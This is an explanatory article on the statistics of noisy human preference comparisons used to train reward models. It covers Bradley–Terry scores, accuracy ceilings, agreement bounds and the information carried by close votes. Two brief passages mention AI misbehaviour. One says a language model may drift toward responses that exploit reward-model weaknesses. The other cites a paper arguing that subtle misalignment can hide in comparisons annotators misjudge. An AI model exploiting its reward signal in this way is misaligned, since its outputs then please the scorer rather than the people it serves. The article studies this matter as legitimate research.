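# Noise and disagreement in the human preference comparisons used to train AI systems

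## How comparisons become training data, and why two choices can differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it because many requests, such as those for a poem or advice, have no correct answer that a test could check for. Most people can still read two responses and pick one. A pairwise comparison is the record of one person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. The person who chooses is called an annotator, whether they are a paid contractor or an ordinary user.

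Annotators often disagree, and an annotator who sees the same pair of responses twice may choose differently the second time. Only some of this variation carries information about what people want, and how much a model can learn from the choices depends on that share.

### From a prompt to a trained model

MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses to prompts. Four annotators read each pair and chose between the two responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical pair, for a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

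That choice becomes training data through a sequence that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to build InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. They began with a language model that had already learned to imitate answers written by people. Such a model draws each word or word fragment at random from a probability distribution, so it can produce different responses to the same prompt. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. A ranking cannot contradict itself, so comparisons from one ranking look more consistent than separate choices might have been. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted, and the researchers asked them to skip a prompt if the task was very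 unclear.

Ouyang and colleagues then used the choices to train a reward model. They took a language model, removed its final layer, and trained it on comparisons from 33,000 prompts to output a single score for a prompt and response together. They used these scores to train the original language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that without this penalty, the language model may drift towards responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

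Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, making each chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. It uses the same assumption about how scores relate to choices, but calculates a response's score from how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under the starting model.

Preference data loses much of what an annotator might have expressed. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* describes several collection interfaces. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no tie, so annotators had to favor one answer in every pair, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. An annotator who barely preferred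 the short necklace answer and one who found the long answer unbearable then produce identical training records.

### Choice as a matter of probability

Reward model training has to treat each recorded choice as one that could have gone the other way. The preference probability, written p, is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator on a random occasion chooses the first response. A comparison is a close call when p is near one half.

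The idea that choice is random in this sense is much older than machine learning. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone noted that the same observer judges the same pair differently on successive occasions. He proposed that the impression made by an object, such as a specimen of handwriting, fluctuates around its most common value. The observer compares two momentary impressions, so the specimen that usually seems better will sometimes lose. Thurstone modeled these fluctuations with the normal distribution. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that uses the logistic function instead, which is easier to compute. Agresti (1992) illustrates paired-comparison data with wine-tasters who compare brands of chardonnay two at a time.

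The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score, s₁ and s₂, and assumes that only the difference between them matters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s₁ − s₂

Solving the formula for the score gap, d, gives d = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the first response wins, so score gaps are in log-odds units.

| Score gap | Preference probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
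| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

A negative gap reverses the odds, so at −1 the first response wins 27% of the time. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, so a score has no meaning by itself. Liu and colleagues also point out that the formula has no term for the annotator. It assumes that everyone's choices come from the same probabilities.

### Fitting the scores and checking them

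Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become probable under the formula. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−g))], where g = score of chosen response − score of rejected response

If the reward model scores the short necklace answer 1 point above the long one, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chooses the short answer and 1.31 when the annotator chooses the long one. If the gap were 3 points, the losses would be 0.05 and 3.05. The larger gap lowers the loss slightly when the annotator agrees with the model and raises it much more when the annotator disagrees.

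Suppose a fraction p of a large number of annotators choose the first response. The slope of the average loss with respect to the score gap is then the predicted probability of that choice minus p, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals p. The best gap is therefore small when annotators are almost evenly split and large when most of them agree. In practice, the training data seldom include many choices on one pair, so the reward model has to estimate p from choices on similar pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a single pass through the data as the most common practice, because repeated passes can lead the model to memorise individual labels.

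Researchers usually measure a finished reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the contractors whose choices were used in training and 69.6% on those whose choices were not.

Accuracy takes no account of the size of the gap: a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 3. It also counts every unexpected choice as the model's error, even if the annotator would have chosen the other way an hour later. A score of 72% might therefore belong to a mediocre model of predictable people or a very good model of unpredictable ones. (Even a model that knew every preference probability would fall short of 100%.)

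### Four reasons for different labels

Suppose that the short necklace answer wins 60% of the time. At least four states of affairs could produce that figure.

The two answers may be nearly equal in value, even if they look very different. If the extra detail in the long answer is worth about as much to each annotator as the time it takes to read, something trivial decides the choice, such as which answer came first or a phrase the annotator happened to notice.

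Annotators may also have a taste difference, meaning that they consistently prefer different responses. For example, 60 out of 100 annotators might always choose the quick answer, while the other 40 always choose the full list. The pair is then a close call for the group, even though each annotator has a clear preference.

One person may also make different choices on the same pair at different times, which is called within-person variation. An annotator in a hurry on Monday might prefer the short answer, but choose the long one on Friday, when they have a present to buy and read it with interest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of behavioural research in which people form a preference when asked, from whatever considerations are in mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that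 the conditions of annotation work change a rater's state during a session, which in turn changes their labels.

Finally, an annotator may misread or make a mistake. Suppose the long answer wrongly states that silver never tarnishes. Everyone who notices the error chooses the short answer, but forty annotators in a hundred miss it. Skimming is not necessarily the cause. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read the responses they were comparing, found no link in its data between reading less of a response and disagreeing more. It did find that disagreement went with longer and more circular reading paths.

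To find which causes matter most, Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which annotators had disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They allowed several causes per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and factual or other errors in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error.

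That is good evidence against treating every minority vote as a mistake, but weaker evidence of how disagreements divide among the four reasons. The researchers inferred causes from the texts, so even when two responses differed in length, that difference might not have caused the disagreement. Their classifications matched only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They also excluded pairs on which annotators expressed no more than slight preferences, where the two responses would most often be nearly equal. No annotator judged the same pair twice, so the study could not distinguish a passing mood from a lasting taste.

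### What a single label leaves out

In all four versions of the necklace example, a randomly drawn annotator chooses the short answer with probability 0.6, so one label cannot distinguish them. Asking a second person does not help, since two different annotators would make the same choice 52% of the time in every version (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The results differ between versions only when the same person answers again. The table shows how often that person would repeat the first choice, assuming pure cases and no memory of the earlier answer.

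| Reason for the 60% | An hour later | Another week | The same day, after a check of both answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal responses | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Taste differences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Variation from day to day | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| An overlooked error | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Real pairs will mix these causes, and repeating the question can't separate all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another takes to mean actionable. The two are answering different questions, but they may each choose consistently, which makes their disagreement look like a difference in taste. The remedy is clearer instructions, not a model of each person's taste.

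Many datasets do not allow even the simpler checks. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, could not use PRISM, a large collection of human feedback, because only one participant judged each conversation. It also had to leave out HelpSteer2, because the released version held combined scores without annotator identities. If a dataset identifies its annotators, one label per pair can still provide some evidence of a person's tastes. Someone who picks the shorter answer in fifty different pairs probably likes short answers, though this inference assumes that the taste carries over from one pair to the next.

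### What "irreducible" means

Statisticians often divide a model's uncertainty into an epistemic part, which more knowledge could remove, and an aleatoric part, which is due to chance. They call the aleatoric part irreducible, and the standard example is a coin toss. The boundary is harder to draw for human choices because it depends on the information the model receives. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two classes of data points that overlap when the model has one measurement of each point but separate cleanly when it has two, so the apparent chance was due to a missing measurement.

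The same thing happens with the necklace. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the responses can do no better than predict the short answer every time, and it will be wrong in 40% of cases whichever of the four reasons is responsible. If the cause is taste, giving the model the annotator's identity and earlier choices can reduce the error to zero. If the cause is day-to-day variation, the annotator's identity doesn't help, but knowing that the person was in a hurry might. If the answers are nearly equal and trivial accidents decide the choice, the error stays at 40% unless someone records the accidents. Irreducible noise is therefore the error that even the best possible model would make with the information it receives.

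Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that a model can have uncertainty that no amount of its usual training data will reduce, but that a single observation of another kind removes. For example, a million anonymous single labels on the necklace pair would give a very precise estimate of the 60%, but would not show whether a particular annotator would choose the same way next week. Repeat judgments from a few dozen people would begin to show this.

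However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so a reward model that takes the annotator's identity as an input may predict worse than a simpler one if it has only a handful of choices from each person. Extra information can also make an individual prediction less certain. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property whose estimated chance of sale is close to zero until the model's inputs include the fact that it is a Park Avenue penthouse, which moves the estimate closer to one half. Similarly, a model can be confident about which response the average person would prefer but much less certain once it includes a particular annotator's history.

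## The best accuracy any reward model can reach

On the necklace pair, a reward model that receives only the prompt and the two responses can predict at most 60% of choices. The limit is close to 100% when one response is rude and wrong, because nearly everyone will choose the other. The best achievable accuracy on a dataset is the average of these limits over all its pairs.

To find the limit for one pair, suppose that annotators choose the first response with probability p. A model that predicts the first response is right with probability p, and a model that predicts the second is right with probability 1 − p. Switching between the two predictions at random gives a result somewhere in between. The best a model can do is predict the more popular response every time, which succeeds with probability max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two numbers. So

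best achievable accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

Statisticians call the remainder, the average of min(p, 1 − p), the Bayes error. More training data or a larger model cannot reduce it.

The formula does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model, so it limits every kind of predictor. A model that gives each response a single score can have a lower limit. If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6, a scoring model gets at least one of the three pairs backwards. Its accuracy is therefore at most 53%, while a model that treated each pair separately could reach 60%. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare AI-generated graphic designs. The majority votes of five designers formed such a circle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Random votes would form one on about 21%, so many of these circles may have arisen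 by chance from close votes.

### Bounds from the agreement rate

Few datasets contain enough votes to show the preference probability of every pair. The agreement rate, written a, is easier to measure because it needs only two people's choices on each pair. Two randomly drawn annotators both choose the first response with probability p², and both choose the second with probability (1 − p)². So

a = average of p² + (1 − p)²

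The average agreement rate cannot exceed the average limit on accuracy, because agreement cannot exceed the limit on any single pair. If the more popular response's probability is ½ + x, where x is 0 for an even split and ½ for a unanimous pair, then the limit on accuracy for that pair is ½ + x and the agreement rate is ½ + 2x². Since x is never more than ½, 2x² is never more than x.

The upper bound uses the fact that the average of some numbers is never larger than the square root of the average of their squares. The average of x² is (2a − 1)/4, so the average of x is at most √(2a − 1)/2. Together,

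a ≤ best achievable accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

A dataset's ceiling within this range depends on how its disagreement is spread over the pairs. The ceiling is at the lower end, a, if every pair is either unanimous or an even split. It is at the upper end if annotators split in the same proportion on every pair.

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Mix that produces it | Highest possible ceiling | Mix that produces it |
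|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.63 | 26% unanimous, 74% evenly split | 0.75 | The favorite wins 75% of the time on every pair |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split | 0.84 | The favorite wins 84% of the time on every pair |

A reward model's accuracy can narrow the range of possible ceilings. If a model predicts 70% of fresh choices in a large dataset with an agreement rate of 0.63, the ceiling cannot be much below 70%, and the model is at most about five points short of it. An accuracy of 80% on the same data would suggest that test comparisons had leaked into the training set.

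Both bounds are a version of a result that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967 about the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar item in the training data. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour becomes practically identical to the new item, so the rule is wrong whenever two independent labels for the same item differ. For two classes, this happens at the rate 1 − a. Using one annotator's choice to predict another's is the same rule with a perfect match. Cover and Hart proved that the rule's error is at least the Bayes error, R, and at most 2R(1 − R). Substituting 1 − a for the rule's error and solving for R gives the two bounds above.

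### Why a model can beat human agreement

The lower bound shows that the best accuracy a reward model can reach is at least the rate at which annotators agree with each other. If annotators agree 63% of the time, the best possible model can agree with them at least that often, and possibly more. Machine-learning researchers often mistake the agreement rate for the maximum.

On the necklace pair, two annotators agree 52% of the time, but a model that always predicts the short answer agrees with a randomly drawn annotator 60% of the time. When one person's choice is used to predict another's, both choices contain chance variation. Always predicting the more popular answer removes one of these two sources, so the model agrees more often without detecting anything in the texts that people missed.

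*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labeled items at random, with probabilities that followed a logistic function of a single measurement. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels and tested it on 100 new items, repeating the procedure 100 times. The annotators matched each other with an average F1 score of 0.58, while the model matched them with 0.67. F1 is a common measure of labeling performance, and in a balanced case like this one it is close to plain accuracy. Since the two annotators used the same probabilities, the result applies equally to one annotator who labels everything twice.

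The model kept its advantage in many further simulations where the annotators had different thresholds for a positive label, but it could lose when their choices depended on a second measurement that it did not receive. A reward model whose accuracy is below the rate of human agreement therefore lacks information that people respond to, or hasn't learned to use it.

Researchers can abandon useful datasets if they treat the agreement rate as the best possible accuracy when it is only a lower bound on it. Richie and colleagues cite a team that built a new set of word-similarity judgments partly because models had reached the agreement rate on the old sets, though models may still have had room to improve on them.

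Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use the agreement rate to bound the average annotator's accuracy. They assume that each item has a correct label that nobody can observe, and that an annotator is no less likely to be right when another annotator is right. The average annotator's accuracy is then at most the square root of the agreement rate, or 0.79 when a = 0.63, and a model whose accuracy is demonstrably higher is better than the average annotator. This reasoning suits questions that have a correct answer, such as whether silver tarnishes. The necklace pair may have no correct choice beyond what people prefer, and on such pairs a model whose accuracy exceeds the human agreement rate may only be predicting the majority choice.

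### Estimating the ceiling from votes

Several studies try to estimate the ceiling as a single value rather than a range. In *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, human annotators choosing among three labels had a pairwise agreement of 0.717. Assuming that everyone errs at the same rate on every item, the study calculated that a typical annotator would match the underlying correct label 83.9% of the time. With two labels, the same assumption gives the upper end of the bound above.

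*TripScore* also provides a check on the assumption that annotators are equally likely to err on every item. Under that assumption, all three annotators should agree on 59.2% of items, and they agreed on 59.0%. If the items had instead been a mix of unanimous cases and items on which annotators simply guessed, the same pairwise agreement would have implied about 62%.

This check would not work on pairwise comparisons because, with only two options, the chance that three people all agree is (3a − 1)/2, whatever the mix of close and clear pairs. A fourth vote gives only a little information. When a = 0.63, four people all agree on 35% of pairs at the lower end of the range and 33% at the upper end, and it takes many pairs to detect such a small difference.

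With many votes on each pair, researchers can estimate p for every pair and average the pairs' accuracy limits. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed this method for classification in general in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* They estimate the Bayes error by averaging the smaller of each item's two class probabilities, without training a model or looking at the items. The estimate is correct on average if the probabilities are exact.

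Vote shares only estimate those probabilities, and the errors don't cancel out. A single vote is always unanimous, so it implies a ceiling of 100%. Five votes on an evenly split pair must come out at least 3–2, which makes one response look more popular than it is. The table shows the average majority share among five votes.

| Favorite's true probability | Average majority share among five votes |
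|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that this bias always makes the lowest possible error look too small. The bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of votes for clear pairs, but only with the square root of that number for pairs where preferences are split almost evenly, so collecting four times as many votes on those pairs only halves it.

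In the five-vote panels of Zhu and colleagues, designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%, for an average majority share of 0.741. Zhu and colleagues treat this figure as the rate at which a single designer agrees with the majority of the other four, and use it as the accuracy ceiling. But it counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. Leaving that vote out, and counting ties as half right, gives about 0.60. The same splits imply that two designers agree on a pair only 58% of the time, so a model without information about the designers could predict at most about 69% of their individual choices.

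Ushio and colleagues show that a trained model's probabilities can't reliably make up for a shortage of votes just because the model is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If the order of responses in a dataset is random, a model that outputs 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, because the first response wins half the time. But it implies a ceiling of 50% even if annotators are unanimous on every pair. They prove that a standard correction, isotonic calibration, gives a reliable estimate of the ceiling if the original probabilities correctly rank the pairs by how likely the first response is to win.

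The votes also have to come from the same kind of people, working under the same conditions, as the test labels. Ishida and colleagues found that an image classifier appeared to beat the estimated Bayes error on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, which should be impossible. The estimate was based on about 50 annotators per image, who saw only shrunken pictures, while the official labels came largely from the search terms used to find the full-size originals. When the researchers tested the classifier on labels drawn from the 50 annotators, its error matched or slightly exceeded the estimate. Similarly, a ceiling calculated from hurried annotators may not apply to careful ones.

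*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines how much the choice of statistical method can change the estimated ceiling. Its main dataset, GoEmotions, has about 3.4 annotators for each piece of text. Depending on the method, the share of one classifier's errors that no model could have avoided ranged from 38%, which would put the classifier far below the ceiling, to an impossible 103%, which would put it above. After further checks, the only claim that held under every method was that at least 33% of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. Ceilings estimated from three votes per preference pair deserve similar caution, especially since the bias is worst for close calls, which may be common in preference data.

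*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) extends this work to measures that remain informative when one class is rare. Plain accuracy is misleading then because a model can score well by always predicting the common class. Pairwise comparisons don't have this problem if the order of the responses is random, since each position then wins half the time.

### How the spread of score gaps sets the ceiling

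Under the Bradley–Terry model, accuracy on a pair with score gap d is limited to 1 / (1 + e^(−|d|)). The limit for a whole dataset therefore depends on how widely its score gaps are spread. Suppose the gaps follow a normal distribution with standard deviation t, centered on zero because the order of the responses is arbitrary.

The average limit has no simple exact formula, but Thurstone's normal version of the model gives a close approximation. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) treats the logistic and normal versions as two cases of one general comparison model. The logistic curve nearly matches the cumulative curve of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.7. An annotator therefore behaves almost as if they added normal noise with that standard deviation to the true gap and chose the first response if the total was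 positive. The best model predicts from the true gap alone, so it matches the annotator's choice when the noise doesn't change the sign of the gap.

To find how often that happens, plot each choice as a point, with d/t on one axis and the noise divided by 1.7 on the other. The points scatter evenly in every direction. Among points with a positive gap, which cover a half circle, the noise leaves the sign unchanged over an angle of π/2 + arctan(t/1.7) out of π. Negative gaps give the same fraction. So

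best achievable accuracy ≈ ½ + arctan(t/1.7)/π

The table adds the agreement rate under the same approximation, and the upper bound that someone who knew only the agreement rate would calculate.

| Spread of score gaps, t | Agreement rate | Best achievable accuracy | Upper bound from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 78% | 81% |
| 3 | 77% | 84% | 87% |
| 4 | 82% | 87% | 90% |

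The row for t = 1 matches the simulation by Richie and colleagues, whose artificial annotators had log-odds with a standard deviation of 1. If gaps are normally distributed, the formula gives a ceiling of about 72% for the earlier case with an agreement rate of 0.63, and about 80% for the one with 0.73. Both ceilings are nearer the upper end of their ranges because a normal distribution contains many moderately close pairs and relatively few that are exactly even or unanimous.

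The spread t depends on how developers choose the responses as well as on the people who judge them. Two drafts from the same language model are often similar in quality, so t is small. Pairing a strong model with a weak one makes t larger and raises the ceiling, even if the annotators are just as inconsistent as before. Removing close calls from a test set also raises the ceiling. With t = 1, discarding pairs with a gap smaller than 0.5 removes 38% of the data and raises the ceiling from about 67% to 75%. A reward model's accuracy would probably rise too, even though the model had not improved.

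### Separating taste from within-person variation

The ceilings so far apply to a model that receives no information about the annotator. Two hypothetical populations judging responses A and B show how much such information could help. In the first, 70% of people always choose A and the other 30% always choose B. In the second, each person chooses A 70% of the time.

| | 70% always choose A | Everyone chooses A 70% of the time |
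|---|---|---|
| Preference probability, p | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agreement between two people | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Agreement of one person with themselves | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Best accuracy without knowing who is judging | 70% | 70% |
| Best accuracy knowing each person's own probabilities | 100% | 70% |

As with the necklace pair, only repeated choices by the same people can tell the two populations apart.

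Most real populations will be mixtures of the two. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i chooses A on a random occasion, so that p is the average of pᵢ over people. Two different people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). One person asked twice disagrees with themselves with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), assuming that the first answer doesn't influence the second. Averaged over people, this self-disagreement equals 2p(1 − p) minus twice the variance of pᵢ. The variance measures how much people's own probabilities differ, so the part of disagreement that disappears when the same person answers again is the part due to taste:

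share of disagreement due to taste = 1 − (self-disagreement / between-person disagreement)

The share of disagreement due to taste is 1 − 0/0.42 = 100% for the population with fixed choices and 1 − 0.42/0.42 = 0% for the population in which everyone wavers equally. Now suppose three-quarters of people choose A 85% of the time and the rest choose it 25% of the time. The overall preference probability is still 0.70, but self-disagreement is 0.285, so taste accounts for 32% of the disagreement. Knowing which group the annotator belongs to would raise the best accuracy from 70% to 82.5%.

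The earlier bounds also apply if a model has each person's own probabilities, so the ceiling lies between the self-agreement rate, s, and (1 + √(2s − 1))/2. In the intermediate case, s is 0.715, which gives a range of 71.5% to 82.8%. To apply either formula to a whole dataset, researchers need both disagreement rates for the same pairs and population, which retest studies can provide.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the underlying identity without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. They also consider a third explanation, that annotators who have no preference, or who find both responses unacceptable, still have to pick one if the interface doesn't allow a tie. Wavering, opposed tastes and people who would have declined to choose could therefore each produce an anonymous 50–50 split on its own. Repeated judgments measure the taste component, and an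 option to abstain measures the share who would decline.

In simulations, a rule using 512 anonymous votes per pair did little better than chance at identifying the correct explanation. Adding repeated judgments let the rule identify differences in taste, but identifying all three cases also required abstentions. The data were artificial and built to match the theory, so the results confirm the logic but don't show which explanation is common among real annotators.

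The formula counts any consistent difference between people as taste, even one that comes from reading the instructions differently. Saravanan and colleagues caution that persistent disagreement need not reflect different values. The taste share will also look too large if annotators remember their first answers and repeat them.

*Consistency is Key* (2023) argues for reporting how much annotators agree with themselves as well as with each other, so that researchers can distinguish these two sources of variation. Its systematic review found that studies of language data very rarely report whether annotators agree with themselves.

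### Why majority labels and log loss have different limits

Many test sets label each comparison with the majority of several votes instead of one person's choice. This raises the highest accuracy a model can reach, because chance variation partly cancels out. If the short necklace answer wins each vote with probability 0.6, it wins at least three votes out of five with probability 0.68. A model that always predicts the short answer is therefore right 68% of the time on majority labels, compared with 60% on single votes.

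| Favorite's probability on each vote | Ceiling for one vote | Ceiling for the majority of 5 | Ceiling for the majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |

With enough votes, the ceiling on predicting the majority label approaches 100% for every pair that isn't evenly split. A model could then predict every majority label correctly and still get 40% of individual choices wrong on pairs like the necklace one. An accuracy of 75% against five-vote majorities is a weaker result than 75% against single choices on the same pairs, so a ranking of reward models shouldn't mix the two. For the same reason, the 69% limit on predicting individual designers in *TASTE* doesn't apply to predicting the panel's verdict. If each designer chose the favorite with probability 0.69 on every pair, a model could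 predict the majority of five designers about 82% of the time.

Log loss, the quantity that reward model training minimizes, has a floor instead of a ceiling. A model that assigns the correct probability p to a pair has an average loss of

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The lowest average log loss a reward model can reach on new choices between two responses is the entropy of the choice. If p is the probability that people choose the first response, the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 for an even split, 0.67 when p = 0.6 and 0.33 when p = 0.9. It is zero only when everyone makes the same choice every time. Training loss can fall below the entropy if the model memorizes individual labels.

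Unlike accuracy, log loss penalizes a model for being too confident. Suppose two models both favor the short necklace answer, one with a probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.99. Each is right 60% of the time, which is the best achievable accuracy, but the average loss is 0.67 for the first model and 1.85 for the second.

Datasets with the same maximum accuracy can have different minimum log losses. If half the pairs are unanimous and half are evenly split, the best achievable accuracy is 75% and the lowest average loss is 0.35. If the favorite wins 75% of the time on every pair, the best accuracy is also 75%, but the lowest loss is 0.56. The loss can be lower in the first dataset because a good model can assign a probability near 1 to the favorite in each unanimous pair.

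## How much a close call can teach

Suppose the short necklace answer wins 55% of the time. One more annotator's vote is then barely better than a coin toss as evidence of which answer people prefer. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote gives the most information about the size of the score gap when the pair is nearly even.

| Favorite's probability, p | Bits about the direction, per vote | Fisher information about the score gap, per vote | Votes needed to establish the direction |
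|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.25 | About 380 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 | About 12 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 2–3 |

The figures in bits apply to someone who knows how often the favorite wins but has no idea which response it is. A vote that identified the favorite for certain would supply one bit. A real vote supplies one bit minus the entropy of the choice (in base 2), which is almost nothing when p = 0.55.

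Fisher information measures how precisely votes can pin down an unknown number. After n votes, a good estimate is typically off by about 1/√(n × information per vote). Under the Bradley–Terry model, if votes are independent and all annotators have the same probability p of preferring the favorite, each vote carries p(1 − p) of information about the score gap. This peaks at an even split because the win rate is most sensitive to the gap there. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.5 raises the favorite's win rate from 50% to 62%, while widening it from 3 to 3.5 raises it only from 95% to 97%.

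The last column gives the number of votes at which a 95% confidence interval, centered on the expected vote share, just excludes one half. Actual vote shares vary, so the interval from a panel of that size excludes one half only about half the time. The calculation also uses a normal approximation, which underestimates the votes needed when panels are very small. An exact two-sided test needs at least six unanimous votes. If the majority only has to be right 95% of the time, about 270, 9 and 3 votes are enough.

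With 100 votes on each pair, the estimated gap for p = 0.55 would be about 0.20, with a typical error of 0.20. For p = 0.90, it would be about 2.20, with a typical error of 0.33. The estimate for the close call is more precise, but its error is as large as the gap itself, so we can't tell whether the gap is positive or negative.

### What a vote teaches a reward model

To judge new pairs, a reward model has to learn which features of a response raise its score. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the last layer of a reward model as a weighted sum of features. The information a comparison gives about the weights is then p(1 − p) times the squared difference in features between the two responses (or, with many features, the matrix version of that square).

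This changes which pairs are worth labeling. Two nearly identical drafts split annotators evenly, but the model learns almost nothing from the vote because their features barely differ. The necklace answers also split annotators, but they differ greatly in length and detail, so a vote on them helps show how much extra detail people want in return for extra reading.

If the responses differ in only one feature, a pair with a fairly predictable winner is more informative than a close call. Suppose length is the only difference, and the score gap grows in proportion to it. A pair with p = 0.90 then gives about 44 times as much information about the weight on length as a pair with p = 0.55. The information peaks when p is about 0.92 and falls as the outcome becomes certain. Shen and colleagues make the same point about chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little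 about how good either of them is.

### What a mistake costs

When two responses are nearly equal in value, learning the wrong preference does little harm. A language model that writes the less popular response loses 0.2 points of score at p = 0.55 and 2.2 at p = 0.90. Close calls produce many more minority labels, but the smaller loss outweighs this. A system that relied on a single label for each pair would lose an average of 0.09 points at p = 0.55, 0.27 at p = 0.75 and 0.22 at p = 0.90.

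That reasoning fails if the even split comes from people who want opposite things. Suppose 70% of people prefer the short necklace answer by 1 point and 30% prefer the long one by 5 points. The short answer wins 51% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes finds a gap of about 0.05 in its favor. But the average of people's own gaps favors the long answer by 0.8 points. Giving everyone the short answer also costs an average of 1.5 points compared with giving each group the answer it prefers. (These sums assume that a point means as much to one person as to another.)

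Mistakes also do more harm when annotators overlook something important. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", where a large difference takes effort to notice. If most annotators miss a response's false claim that silver never tarnishes, their votes may split almost evenly, and the reward model learns to give the claim little weight. The paper argues that subtle misalignment is most likely to go unnoticed in these hidden cases.

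### Why active learning and filtering give opposite advice

In active learning, a model helps choose which examples people should label. The simplest version for preferences sends annotators the pairs for which the predicted probability that one response is preferred is closest to one half. Developers who filter their data do the opposite and discard pairs with a small estimated gap between the responses, because the labels on those pairs are almost random.

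A reward model may predict a 50% chance that people will prefer one response to another because it has learned that they are split, or because it hasn't learned which response they prefer. Developers can tell these cases apart by training several reward models and comparing their predictions. If every model predicts 50%, a vote can't distinguish between them. If half predict 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but one vote supplies 0.53 bits about which half is right. Active learning should select pairs of responses on which the models disagree in this way.

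*AERO* (2026) combines the two rules. To choose pairs for its expensive label source, it first excludes those whose estimated preference probability lies between 0.29 and 0.71, which it treats as intrinsically ambiguous, and then looks for pairs on which its reward models disagree. If score gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the excluded band contains 63% of all pairs, and a vote on any of them carries at least 82% of the maximum information about the gap.

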